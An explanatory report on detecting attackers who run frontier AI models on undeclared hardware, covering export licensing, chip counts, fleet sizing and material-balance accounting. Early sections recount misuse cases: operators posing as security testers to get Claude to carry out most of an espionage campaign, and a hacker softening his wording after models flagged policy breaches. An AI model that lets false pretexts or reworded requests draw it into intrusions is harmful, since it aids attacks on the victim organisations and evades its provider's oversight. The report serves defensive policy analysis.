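# Detecting unlicensed frontier-scale AI inference capacity through hardware markets

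## What unlicensed inference capacity is and why an attacker would want it

Large AI models run on specialised processors that only a few companies can design and manufacture. Selling, shipping and powering these processors leaves records, which researchers have proposed using to find undeclared computing hardware. One aim is to find attackers who want to use a powerful model for hacking or weapons work without being monitored.

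Most people use a model through its developer's service, which runs the model on the developer's computers. The developer can therefore inspect an attacker's requests and close the attacker's account. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes one case. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude's coding tool to break into organisations. The group, which Anthropic labelled GTG-1002, targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. The operators had told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people stepped in mainly to approve the move from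 scouting to attack and to decide which data to take.

At its peak the campaign sent thousands of requests, often several a second, and this sustained activity eventually led to its detection. Over the next ten days investigators mapped the operation, banned accounts as they found them and notified victims. If the group had run a comparable model on its own machines, there would have been no accounts to ban. Each victim might still have noticed an intruder, but would have seen only the break-in on its own systems.

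How much an attacker gains by leaving a hosted service depends on how well the provider monitors it, and monitoring is patchy. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a young man in Addis Ababa who hacked at least 14 companies with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he toned down the wording and carried on. Criminals can also hide by using someone else's account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an attacker who ran further break-ins for about three weeks on a stolen access key.

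Providers do close accounts, though. A study by Anthropic covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. In *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, a commentary on those figures, the law firm Mishcon de Reya warns that more sophisticated actors may turn to open models or other providers to avoid monitoring. This is a guess, since a provider cannot see the actors who avoid its monitoring, but it is reasonable for long campaigns, where each request gives the provider another chance to notice.

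### Weights, chips and how to count them

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Inference is running the model to produce output. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can do this without the developer's knowledge. For a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, suitable hardware means accelerators, or AI chips, which are processors built for the arithmetic of AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 and the newer B200. Inference capacity is a stock of accelerators, with power and network connections, that can run such models at scale.

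Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would supply the same computing capacity. US export law uses a different measure, total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 990 by the bit length gives a total processing performance (TPP) of roughly 15,800. The chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP stays the same. Regulators add up the TPP of each chip in a group. A US rule of November 2026 sets a threshold of 12 million TPP, which is the maximum output of about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation that appears in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

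It is also the output of about 750 H200s, even though the H200 has considerably more memory than the H100. TPP counts only arithmetic. Leaving out memory matters for inference, because the accelerators have to hold the model's weights in memory while it runs.

### Who the attacker might be, and where the weights come from

States are the clearest candidates because they have money, intelligence services that can steal weights, and places to put a data center. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) takes well-resourced states as its main adversary. Some states already use AI in their intrusions. Anthropic's 2026 misuse report describes a Russian espionage operator whose AI agents rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it.

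State-backed firms are harder to judge from the outside because they can order accelerators for ordinary commercial reasons, and the order looks the same however the chips are later used.

There is less evidence that large criminal groups would want unlicensed inference capacity. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists criminal and terrorist groups among the possible recipients of smuggled chips. But the criminals in Anthropic's 2026 report used very little hardware of their own. One operator, a suspected affiliate of the extortion collective ShinyHunters, harvested credentials with ten rented Amazon machines, while Claude ran on a provider's computers. The report is limited evidence, though, because a provider can observe only the criminals who use its service.

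This report does not cover lone hackers. Uren argues that the man in Addis Ababa could now reach the same level of automation by running Qwen 3.6, an open model, on his own machine, and he expects far stronger models to run on desktop computers eventually. If he is right, counting chips will not find small attackers, because their machines look like everyone else's. Hardware markets can only help detect attackers who need to run many copies of a model at once, or a model too large for a small machine.

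An attacker can steal a model's weights or download weights that a developer has published. Models with published weights, known as open models, trail the best closed ones, but the gap may not matter much to an attacker. An independent evaluation that Uren cites found the Chinese model Kimi 2.5 competitive with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on structured cybersecurity tasks, though weaker at discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities. In simulated intelligence and weapons tasks, Anthropic also found open models behind the frontier but often still capable enough to worry about. Users can also easily remove open models' safeguards.

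Theft, whether by hacking or through an insider, would give the attacker a model that its developer never meant to release. The US government briefly tried to control the export of such closed weights through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a January 2025 rule that it never enforced and rescinded in November 2026. An attacker who takes either route still has to get the chips.

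### The chain from chip design to end user

An accelerator passes through seven kinds of organisation before it does any work, and each keeps some record of it.

The designer, such as Nvidia, designs the circuit and holds the specification from which officials calculate a chip's TPP. The foundry, usually the Taiwanese company TSMC, prints the circuit onto silicon wafers, and its order book shows how many wafers it made for each designer. The packager cuts up the wafers, joins each chip to its memory and tests it, so its records show how many working units it finished.

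The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs US export controls, which rely on these early steps. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added procedures for foundries and packagers to check what they are making and for whom. Some of these companies may also attest to a finished chip's characteristics, as the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, though BIS has since narrowed that option for designers from listed countries.

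The server maker mounts several accelerators in one server and can link their serial numbers to the server's. The distributor resells the server, which produces an invoice naming the buyer and, if it crosses a border, a customs entry.

The data centre supplies space, power and cooling, and what its operator knows depends on the arrangement. An operator that owns the servers and rents out their computing power has billing records and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. Heim, Fist and colleagues think such data would probably be enough to tell a large training run from inference (*Governing Through the Cloud*, 2024). Under colocation, where customers install their own servers in rented space, the operator may know little beyond the rental contract and the power draw. The end user has the logs of what the model did, and if that user is an attacker who owns the machines, no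 outsider has a copy.

The records are therefore best at the factory end of the supply chain, where there are few firms, and worst at the other end, where an attacker would be. CNAS complained in 2023 that BIS had no reliable way of knowing where exported chips were supposed to be. Scher and Thiergart still prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. They argue that covert sites may be hard to detect and that the supply chain is narrow enough to monitor.

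### What "unlicensed" means

Hardware can be "unlicensed" in two senses. Its holder may have obtained it or be using it without an export authorisation that existing law requires. Or it may be hardware that would need a permit under a proposed regime that no legislature has adopted.

An export licence is permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient. Since November 2023, exporters have needed one from BIS to supply advanced AI chips to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. BIS guidance of May 2026 confirmed that the requirement also covers those companies' subsidiaries wherever they operate, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

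The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does grant some of these licences. In January 2026 it began to consider certain chips for China case by case, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, although none had shipped by then. Two identical chips in the same city can differ in legal status, and no satellite image or power reading could distinguish them.

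US law has no licence for running a model or for owning the capacity to run one. The closest is the November 2026 rule, which requires a licence when a foreign data centre gives companies from the restricted countries more than 12 million TPP of computing power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) discusses the possibility that BIS is now trying to license the provision of computing capacity "as such", and questions whether it has the statutory authority. But Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the requirement depends on who the end customer is. A criminal group with no connection to a restricted country could rent the same 750 chips for the same break-ins without triggering it.

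Earlier US guidance paid more attention to training, which an attacker with a finished model does not need to do. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, one warning sign BIS named in May 2025 was the supply of chips to data centres that train models for companies from embargoed countries.

WilmerHale and Katten analyse only US law, so the absence of an inference licence there does not show that other countries have none. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their AI processor imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA, but this reporting duty would not be a licence.

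A compute licence of the proposed kind would permit an operator to use hardware, or to run a given model on it, regardless of where the operator is from or how the chips arrived. Heim and colleagues suggest that compute providers, the firms that rent out large-scale hardware, could check that a frontier system has an adequate licence before it runs and refuse to host one that does not. These checks would not cover an attacker who owns the machines and so does not need a provider.

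Scher and Thiergart consider agreements between states in which inspectors count chips on site, and they worry mainly about secret training. One of the tools they find most promising is a cap on the data that can flow in and out of a group of chips, which would keep those chips out of a large distributed training run while still letting them produce text efficiently. The cap would not stop an attacker who already has the weights from running the model. They also discuss monitoring inference, but call it difficult because it requires knowing about every running copy of the model.

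Congress is considering a narrower measure, the Chip Security Act, which would require ways of verifying where advanced chips are. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed in early December 2026. Even if enacted, the law would cover only a chip's location, not its use.

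### What the known cases are about

The public cases of hidden accelerators concern diversion to China. Diversion means moving hardware to a user or place other than the one declared at sale. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* describes US charges from March 2026 against three people accused of conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, and a November 2025 indictment over shipments through Thailand and Malaysia. In November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China, to its list of firms subject to special export restrictions.

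The only use officials have named for such chips is building models. A House committee concluded that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI laboratory, had developed its model on restricted Nvidia hardware. None of these accounts involves an attacker found by monitoring hardware. GTG-1002 was discovered through its use of Claude, and the man in Addis Ababa was discovered because researchers obtained a copy of his files from a server he had compromised. There may be unpublished cases, since an intelligence service that had found an attacker through chip records would have good reason to keep quiet about it.

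The China cases are most relevant to a state or state-backed firm that wants thousands of chips and can pay intermediaries to get them. They are a poor guide to a group that needs far fewer chips, or one that buys them lawfully in a country where no licence is needed, because export prosecutors had no reason to look for either kind of group.

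## How much hardware an attacker needs

The number of accelerator chips an attacker needs depends on the size of the model, how many copies must run at once and how fast each must run. The smallest useful setup is a few chips. A fleet of 30,000 AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks using software tools) could need anywhere from a few hundred to 30,000 chips.

### Fitting the model into memory

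The amount of accelerator memory that a model needs is:

memory = parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory for each running conversation

On 29 October 2026 the French company Mistral released the weights of a model with about a trillion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Mistral concedes that the model could make real attacks easier. At 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter, the weights fill about 1,000 GB. A server with eight H200s, each with 141 GB of memory, has 1,128 GB, so the model only just fits. The trillion is a rounded figure, and 1.05 trillion parameters would leave 78 GB free. Usable memory may also be smaller, because ApX's *Mistral Large 3*, a hardware estimate for the previous Mistral model, counts only 90 percent of an H200's memory as usable, which gives the server about 1,015 GB.

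Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 8 halves the memory needed for the weights to about 500 GB, leaving more than half of the server's memory free. Mistral planned 8-bit and 4-bit versions for four to eight of Nvidia's newer B200 or B300 chips, according to Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*.

All of Mistral Large 4's parameters have to be in memory, even though it uses only a small fraction of them at each step. Each step uses four of its 128 specialised sub-networks plus a shared one, about 52 billion parameters in total.

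The hardware also needs memory for the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a conversation. The cache saves the model from rereading the whole conversation each time it replies. ApX puts it at 352 KB per token for Mistral Large 3, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens, which is normal for a coding agent, would take 35 GB. If Mistral Large 4 needs as much, the eight-H200 server running it at 8 bits has room for three such conversations at once.

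Newer designs need far less cache memory per token. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open model with 1.6 trillion parameters. The cache held about 43 million tokens on eight B300s and 22 million on eight B200s, which have two-thirds of the memory. With the weights at 4 bits, both results come to roughly 35 KB per token, a tenth of the figure for Mistral Large 3.

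A stolen closed model may be larger than Mistral Large 4. Quilici and colleagues think that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 are in the same size range as Kimi K3, an open Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Kimi K3 is too large for a server of eight B200s. Eight B300s can hold its weights and 3.25 million tokens of cache, according to *InferenceX Articles* from SemiAnalysis, the chip-industry research firm that also published Quilici and colleagues' tests. If the size estimate is right, an attacker who steals one of Anthropic's models needs newer chips, or more of them, than someone who downloads Mistral Large 4.

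### How many agents a server can run

Once the model fits, the size of the fleet depends on throughput:

servers = agents × tokens per second for each agent ÷ tokens per second for each server

The last number is hard to choose. The Decoder reports a 2026 industry benchmark in which 288 of Nvidia's GB300 chips running the model DeepSeek-R1 produced about 2.49 million tokens a second, or about 8,600 per chip. At that rate, 30,000 agents producing 20 tokens a second each would need only about 70 chips. But this was an offline test, in which no user waits for an answer, and DeepSeek-R1 is less than half the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Agents also keep returning to long histories, which fill the chips' memory.

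Tests that replay recorded sessions of coding agents give more realistic numbers. Coding agents are a fair stand-in for hacking agents, since the GTG-1002 group used Claude's coding tool for its break-ins. *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes one such test, which the benchmarking company ran on DeepSeek V4 Pro. The sessions last up to 200 turns, and the average request contains about 27,000 tokens. The testers add agents until the system can no longer keep up a set speed. At the slowest of three speed levels, 95 percent of replies must start within 10 seconds, and three-quarters must run at 20 tokens a second or more.

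The company reports the result as agents per megawatt of accelerator power. *AA-AgentPerf and the Infrastructure Bottleneck* (Vaughan, 2026) lists the values for the slowest level as 2,594 for the H200, 21,053 for the B300 and 61,354 for racks that link 72 GB300s. Running 30,000 agents at that level would take 11.6 MW of H200s, 1.4 MW of B300s or 0.5 MW of GB300s.

Converting megawatts into a number of chips requires assuming how much power each chip draws. At their rated maximum of 700 watts each, eight H200s would serve about 15 agents. A GB300, at around 1,400 watts, would serve about 86 agents. If the chips drew less power during the test, each one served fewer agents.

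Quilici and colleagues ran longer sessions, with a median request of 88,000 tokens. They ran 384 sessions at once on eight B300s and 196 on eight B200s. These counts are generous because a session includes pauses while the agent's tools run, and because they did not test against a fixed speed. The Artificial Analysis result for the B300 implies about half as many agents per server, assuming 1.1 kW per chip.

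Kimi K3 did much worse. On eight B300s, throughput stopped rising at about eight sessions because the cache was full and the server had to keep recomputing old conversations. SemiAnalysis found that once the cache was full, fewer than 10 percent of lookups hit it, compared with a theoretical 95 percent.

The table turns these results into fleets, rounded up to whole servers or racks.

| Model and hardware | Chips for 100 agents | Chips for 1,000 agents | Chips for 30,000 agents |
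|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro on GB300 racks | 72 | 72 | 360 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300 servers | 8 | 24 | 632 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200 servers | 8 | 48 | 1,232 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro on H200 servers | 56 | 552 | about 16,500 |
| Kimi K3 on B300 servers | 104 | 1,000 | 30,000 |

The extremes differ by a factor of more than 80 for the same number of agents, so a chip count alone is a poor guide to what a fleet can do. The two bottom rows are the least certain. Artificial Analysis set up the H200 test itself, while Nvidia tuned the B300 and GB300 entries, and the company warns that the H200 may be capable of better performance. The Kimi K3 result dates from the first days after that model's release. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* argues that chips of the H100 and H200 generation run Kimi K3 poorly partly because nobody has written the software needed to spread the model over groups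 of 32 chips. A state with good engineers could write that software itself, but a criminal group would probably have to wait for someone to publish it.

The speed at which agents must run affects the number of chips an attacker needs as much as the type of chip does. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis measured, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each chip's output from 5,900 to 200 tokens a second, so each chip could serve only about 1/300 as many users. An attacker who can let agents work overnight therefore needs far fewer chips than one who has to act faster than a defender.

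### Cost and power at three sizes

Three fleet sizes are useful for judging the detection methods: a single server, 750 H100s (the US licensing threshold of 12 million TPP), and 10,000 H100s or more.

A server with eight H100s is rated at about 10 kW, or 1.3 kW per chip, including the server's processors, memory and fans. For 750 chips that comes to 975 kW. Cooling and power conversion add perhaps 10 to 30 percent, which brings the total to about 1.1 to 1.3 MW. As a rough check, the benchmark fleet that Quilici and colleagues use runs more than 1,000 chips on about 2 MW, or a little under 2 kW each, but many of those chips are newer models that draw more power than an H100.

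SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* puts the full cost of owning an H100 chip at $1.17 an hour and an H200 at $1.22.

| Fleet | Power with cooling | Cost of ownership per year | Agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server of eight H200s | 11–14 kW | about $86,000 | about 15 |
| 750 H100s | 1.1–1.3 MW | about $7.7 million | up to 1,400 |
| 10,000 H100s | 14–17 MW | about $100 million | up to 18,000 |

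The agent numbers in the lower two rows assume H200s. H100s would run fewer agents, since each has only 80 GB of memory and a server of eight cannot hold DeepSeek V4 Pro even at 4 bits.

An attacker would probably pay more than these costs, which are for a hyperscaler (one of the largest cloud companies) and spread the purchase price over the life of the hardware. An attacker would need most of the money upfront and may also have to pay intermediaries. A successful extortion gang could still afford the single server, which draws about as much power as a home car charger. The middle size would suit an intelligence service or a very rich criminal group. The largest, at $100 million a year, is realistic only for states and big companies.

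### Why inference is easier to hide than training

During training, chips must repeatedly synchronize their updates to the model's parameters. In the simplest arrangement, each group of chips processes its own share of the data, calculates a correction for every parameter and exchanges corrections with the other groups before the next step. For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, one exchange is about 2 TB. That would take more than four hours over an ordinary one-gigabit internet connection, and a training run has many steps. Developers therefore put the chips close together and join them with very fast links, which requires large buildings with large power supplies.

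Copies of a trained model don't need to synchronize with each other, and each one only takes in and produces text. A server running 384 agents at 20 tokens a second each sends out about 30 kilobytes of text every second, which a home internet connection can carry. Only the chips that share one copy need fast links. The data cap that Scher and Thiergart propose, for groups of 128 chips in their example, relies on this difference between the data moved within a copy and the data sent outside it.

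The smallest practical site therefore holds one copy of the model, which for Mistral Large 4 takes four to eight chips. An attacker could divide 750 chips among 94 rooms with one server in each, and no room would draw more than about 14 kW. Together the servers would still use more than a megawatt, but that total would not show up at any single electricity meter or building.

An attacker who splits up a fleet to avoid big installations gives up some efficiency. In the Artificial Analysis test, a linked rack of GB300s served about three times as many agents per megawatt as separate B300 servers. Every extra room also needs a lease, an electricity account and someone to look after it, and any of the people involved might talk, so ninety-four rooms could be harder to keep secret than one warehouse, even if each is harder to spot from outside.

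Training is also becoming easier to spread across sites. Scher and Thiergart expect better methods to let several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each carry out a large training run together. Each site would still draw several megawatts. For now, training needs much larger sites than inference does, so a system that can find a secret training centre could miss the same number of chips running a stolen model.

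### Whether serious harm needs a large fleet

A defender might accept missing small sites if one server can do only a little damage, because an attacker who wants to do a lot still has to assemble thousands of chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) set a similar threshold in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They design checks for activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, which they expect to cover frontier development and mass deployment without intruding on smaller users.

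The GTG-1002 campaign is a way to test this. The median reply that Quilici and colleagues recorded was 413 tokens, which would take about 20 seconds to generate at 20 tokens a second. If the campaign's peak rate was five requests a second, around 100 requests would be in progress at any moment during the peak. Some replies are much longer than the median, so the real number might be two or three times higher.

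In the table above, a fleet for 100 agents needs 8 to 104 chips. Tripling the load would raise the worst case to roughly 300 chips, still well below 750. On this estimate, a state-sponsored campaign against some 30 organisations would not need a large fleet. The comparison is imperfect because Claude is a different model and nobody outside Anthropic knows what hardware served those requests, but the margin is wide.

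The argument that attackers need large fleets is stronger for bigger attacks. Running a hundred such campaigns at once, against 3,000 organisations, would require about 10,000 agents working simultaneously. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, that takes 216 B300s (27 servers) or about 5,500 H200s. With a model as large as Kimi K3, it takes 10,000 B300s. The attack might therefore fall on either side of Baker and colleagues' boundary, depending on the attacker's chips and model.

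The amount of hardware an attacker needs also depends on how fast they have to act. An attacker in no hurry can run the campaigns one after another on the same few servers. Large fleets are necessary for harm that has to happen quickly, such as breaking into thousands of networks before anyone repairs a newly discovered flaw. Attackers may run short of people before they run short of chips. GTG-1002's operators still approved the important steps, so a hundred campaigns would need either many more operators or a model trusted to work without them.

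Counting chips can plausibly limit how many targets an attacker hits at once, and how fast. It is much less likely to stop a patient attacker with few targets.

### How cheaper inference shrinks the target

The fleets in the table will get smaller, for three reasons.

Newer chips serve more agents per megawatt and deliver more performance per dollar. By Vaughan's figures, a megawatt of B300s serves eight times as many agents as a megawatt of H200s, and a megawatt of linked GB300s serves 24 times as many. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX* lists a test on the open model Qwen3.5 in which the B300, using 4-bit numbers, gave 12 times the performance per dollar of the H100. SemiAnalysis attributes that gain to four years of hardware development, or a little less than a doubling each year.

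Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, should continue the trend, though early figures vary widely. Nvidia claims up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of the GB300, at 160 tokens a second for each user. SemiAnalysis reported in July 2026 that early Rubin systems gave 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the older GB200 on a different AI model, using figures from the cloud company CoreWeave that it had not verified. The largest gains tend to come at speeds that older chips can barely reach, so an attacker who accepts slower output would gain less from Rubin than Nvidia's headline figure.

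Better software also raises the output of chips that an attacker already has. An update to one widely used serving program raised the output of the same 16 B200s from 508 to 907 tokens a second per chip on DeepSeek-R1. Between February and May 2026, peak output for Qwen3.5 on AMD's MI355X chip rose from 1,300 to 6,400. SemiAnalysis also lists a 110-fold gain in 26 days for DeepSeek V4 Pro on the MI355X, but the starting point was barely working software that produced 20 tokens a second, so this gain is a poor guide to the normal rate of progress. Monitoring hardware markets would not detect any of these gains. A fleet that could run 1,000 agents in February might run several thousand by the summer without its owner buying anything.

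Finally, smaller models are catching up with larger ones. Journal du Net reports that in Mistral's own early results, the 552-billion-parameter DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beat the larger Mistral Large 4 at coding but did worse in finance. At 4 bits, the DeepSeek model's weights take 276 GB, which four H200s can hold with plenty of room for conversations.

The largest open models have grown in the meantime. DeepSeek went from 670 billion parameters in R1 to 1.6 trillion in V4 Pro, and Kimi went from 1 trillion in K2.5 to 2.8 trillion in K3. An attacker who wants the best available model may need as much hardware next year as this year. If today's level of capability is enough, the attacker will need less hardware each year and may eventually be able to do small jobs on consumer graphics cards.

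A count in H100-equivalents reflects part of this change, because a faster chip counts for more. It misses the gains from larger memory, better software and smaller models. Any fixed threshold, whether in chips or in TPP, will therefore allow more agents to run below it each year unless regulators keep lowering it. Each reduction brings more ordinary businesses under the rule.

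## Counting chips from the factory to the data centre

Because so few factories can make accelerators, a government could in principle look for an attacker's hardware by subtraction. It would count all the chips ever made, take away those that their owners have scrapped and those that inspectors have seen in a known building, and ask where the rest are. Nuclear inspectors use this method, called a material balance, to account for uranium and plutonium. For chips the calculation is:

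unaccounted for = chips produced − chips retired − chips verified in place

The figures sit with different companies, and outsiders know some of them much better than others.

| Figure | Who holds it | What outsiders know |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers made for each design | Foundries, mainly TSMC | Very little |
| Working chips after packaging and testing | Packagers | Very little |
| High-bandwidth memory delivered | Memory makers, mainly SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Revenue, but not which accelerators the memory went into |
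| Chips sold | Designers such as Nvidia | Estimated ranges whose top is about twice the bottom |
| Chips retired | Owners | A likely working life of three to six years |
| Chips verified in place | Nobody, for the world as a whole | Nothing |

### From wafers to working chips

Each wafer holds many copies of a circuit, called dies, and some of them turn out faulty. The number of finished accelerators is:

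chips = wafers × dies per wafer × share that work ÷ dies per chip

Suppose a foundry makes 10,000 wafers with 60 large dies on each, for a chip that uses one die. That yields 480,000 chips if 80 percent of the dies work and 420,000 if 70 percent do. An outsider who knows the exact number of wafers, but only that the share of working dies is between 70 and 80 percent, could already be off by as many as 60,000 chips, enough for 80 fleets of 750.

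Chip counts can also be confusing when a chip contains more than one die. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, including the B200 and B300, each have two dies in one package. In late 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the company had shipped six million Blackwell GPUs. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, he was counting dies, so the number of accelerators was three million. A packager's records avoid this problem because the packager counts finished units.

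High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory packaged beside the processor, comes from a separate group of companies, so their supply figures can be used to check the foundry's. Ten million gigabytes would be enough for 125,000 H100s but only about 71,000 H200s, which have more memory per chip. If the foundry's figures implied 200,000 chips, someone would have to explain where the rest of the memory came from. The check works only if the memory makers disclose which chip designs they supplied memory for.

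### What outsiders can work out from sales

Without these production figures, Epoch AI estimates chip sales from revenue. For Nvidia, it takes quarterly revenue from AI computing hardware, splits it among chip models using the company's remarks to investors, and divides each share by an estimated average price. The resulting database, *AI Chip Sales*, gives 90 percent confidence intervals that mostly span a factor of two.

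A small change in the assumed price changes the estimated count by hundreds of thousands of chips. Epoch attributes about $126 billion of revenue to the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200). That is five million chips at $25,000 each, the average that follows from Huang's own round figures, but 4.2 million at $30,000. The difference is 800,000 chips, or more than a thousand fleets of 750, and this is for Nvidia, the company Epoch knows most about. Epoch's model also gives 2.54 million Blackwells up to October 2025, about 15 percent fewer than Nvidia's own figure of three million.

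The evidence is weaker for other designers. Epoch infers the number of Google's chips from what their supplier, Broadcom, tells investors, and it relies on other analysts' estimates for Huawei. It is least confident in its figures for Amazon.

The database also has gaps that matter more for finding attackers than for studying the industry. It groups H200s with H100s because Nvidia never reported them separately, although the H200's larger memory makes it more useful to an attacker. It leaves out gaming chips and rounds sales of one lower-grade data-centre chip, the L40, down to zero.

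The width of Epoch's ranges roughly shows how precisely anyone can estimate chip numbers today from public information. Nvidia knows how many chips it has shipped, so a government that could demand every designer's shipping records would replace most of this guesswork with a count.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the total computing capacity of all AI chips sold worldwide at more than 15 million H100e, based on each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) dates that figure to 8 January 2026 and adds that the chips need over 10 gigawatts of power, roughly twice what New York City uses.

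Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies a larger total. It estimates from court cases and press reports that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, which Epoch calls roughly 3 percent of the world's stock. That implies a world stock of about 22 million H100e, or anywhere from 19 to 26 million because "3 percent" is rounded. This total probably differs from the 15 million figure mainly because of their dates. Epoch's Nvidia revenue data stopped at October 2025, and another three months of growth at recent rates would raise 15 million to 19 or 20 million.

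### One fleet in 29,000

The world has 22 million H100e, so a count of the total would have to be accurate to within about three chips in every 100,000 to reveal a single missing fleet of 750 H100s. An error of 0.1 percent would be 22,000 H100e, enough to hide 29 such fleets.

The stock has also grown since then. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, an Epoch analysis by Li, finds that total 8-bit computing capacity rose 2.6-fold between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, 22 million H100e at the end of 2025 would have become about 35 million by the middle of 2026. The same fleet of 750 H100s would then be one part in 47,000, and a 0.1 percent error in the stock estimate would equal 47 such fleets. By the end of 2026, the stock would be about 57 million and the fleet one part in 76,000.

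These are extrapolations, but other Epoch figures also show fast growth. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) estimates that the total has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At either rate, a fleet that stays the same size gets harder to see in the world total each year.

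An H100e is also more useful to an attacker in some chips than in others. Li's 4.6-fold growth refers to a separate index of how many agent requests a chip can serve at once, which accounts for memory and the links between chips. By this measure, Blackwell chips supplied about 73 percent of the world's capacity in mid-2026 but only half of its peak computing power, according to a Russian summary of the study, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). A hidden H100e of Blackwell chips could therefore serve about 2.7 times as many agents as an average H100e of other chips. The real advantage may be smaller, because the index is calculated rather than measured, and a GB300 running the model Kimi K3 reached only about half the predicted output.

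### Scrapped chips and chips in crates

Epoch does not subtract retired chips from its total because they hardly affect it. If capacity has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, everything sold before 2023 makes up about 3 percent of the stock at the end of 2025. That is smaller than the uncertainty in an industry-wide estimate, but a material balance has to account for it because it amounts to around 600,000 H100e, or 800 fleets. An owner can also remove working chips from the accounts by writing them off as scrap.

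Newly delivered chips cause a bigger mismatch. Epoch counts chips that are ready to install, whether or not anyone has switched them on. When the stock grows 2.6-fold in a year, the latest month's deliveries make up nearly 8 percent of it, or about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025. An inspection of every data centre on 31 December would have missed any of those chips that were still in crates. Most would have had a legitimate explanation, such as a delayed building or a missing power connection. Because some chips will be unaccounted for on any given day, investigators have to ask how long a particular batch has been missing and whether its owner can produce it.

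### Balancing one owner's books

A gap between chip counts is much easier to interpret for one company than for the whole world. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of helping to supply chips to China, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Errors in world production figures cannot explain the difference of about 50,000 chips, or 37 percent of the imports.

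A gap of this kind is grounds for an inspection but doesn't prove diversion. Under Epoch's own model, it is possible that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China. A missing fleet of 750 chips would be noticeable in the accounts of a medium-sized buyer with 10,000 chips, where it would be 7.5 percent of the total. At a cloud company with two million chips, it would be less than 0.04 percent and might be mistaken for a few faulty deliveries and a spreadsheet error.

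The method has a more basic limit: a material balance can show that hardware is where its owner says it is, but not what the hardware is doing. The China cases don't bring this out because investigators there were looking for chips that had left the place where they were supposed to be. An attacker who buys 750 chips in its own name and keeps them at the declared address has no missing chips. Inspectors would find every one of them and subtract them as "verified in place".

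### What a chip registry would record

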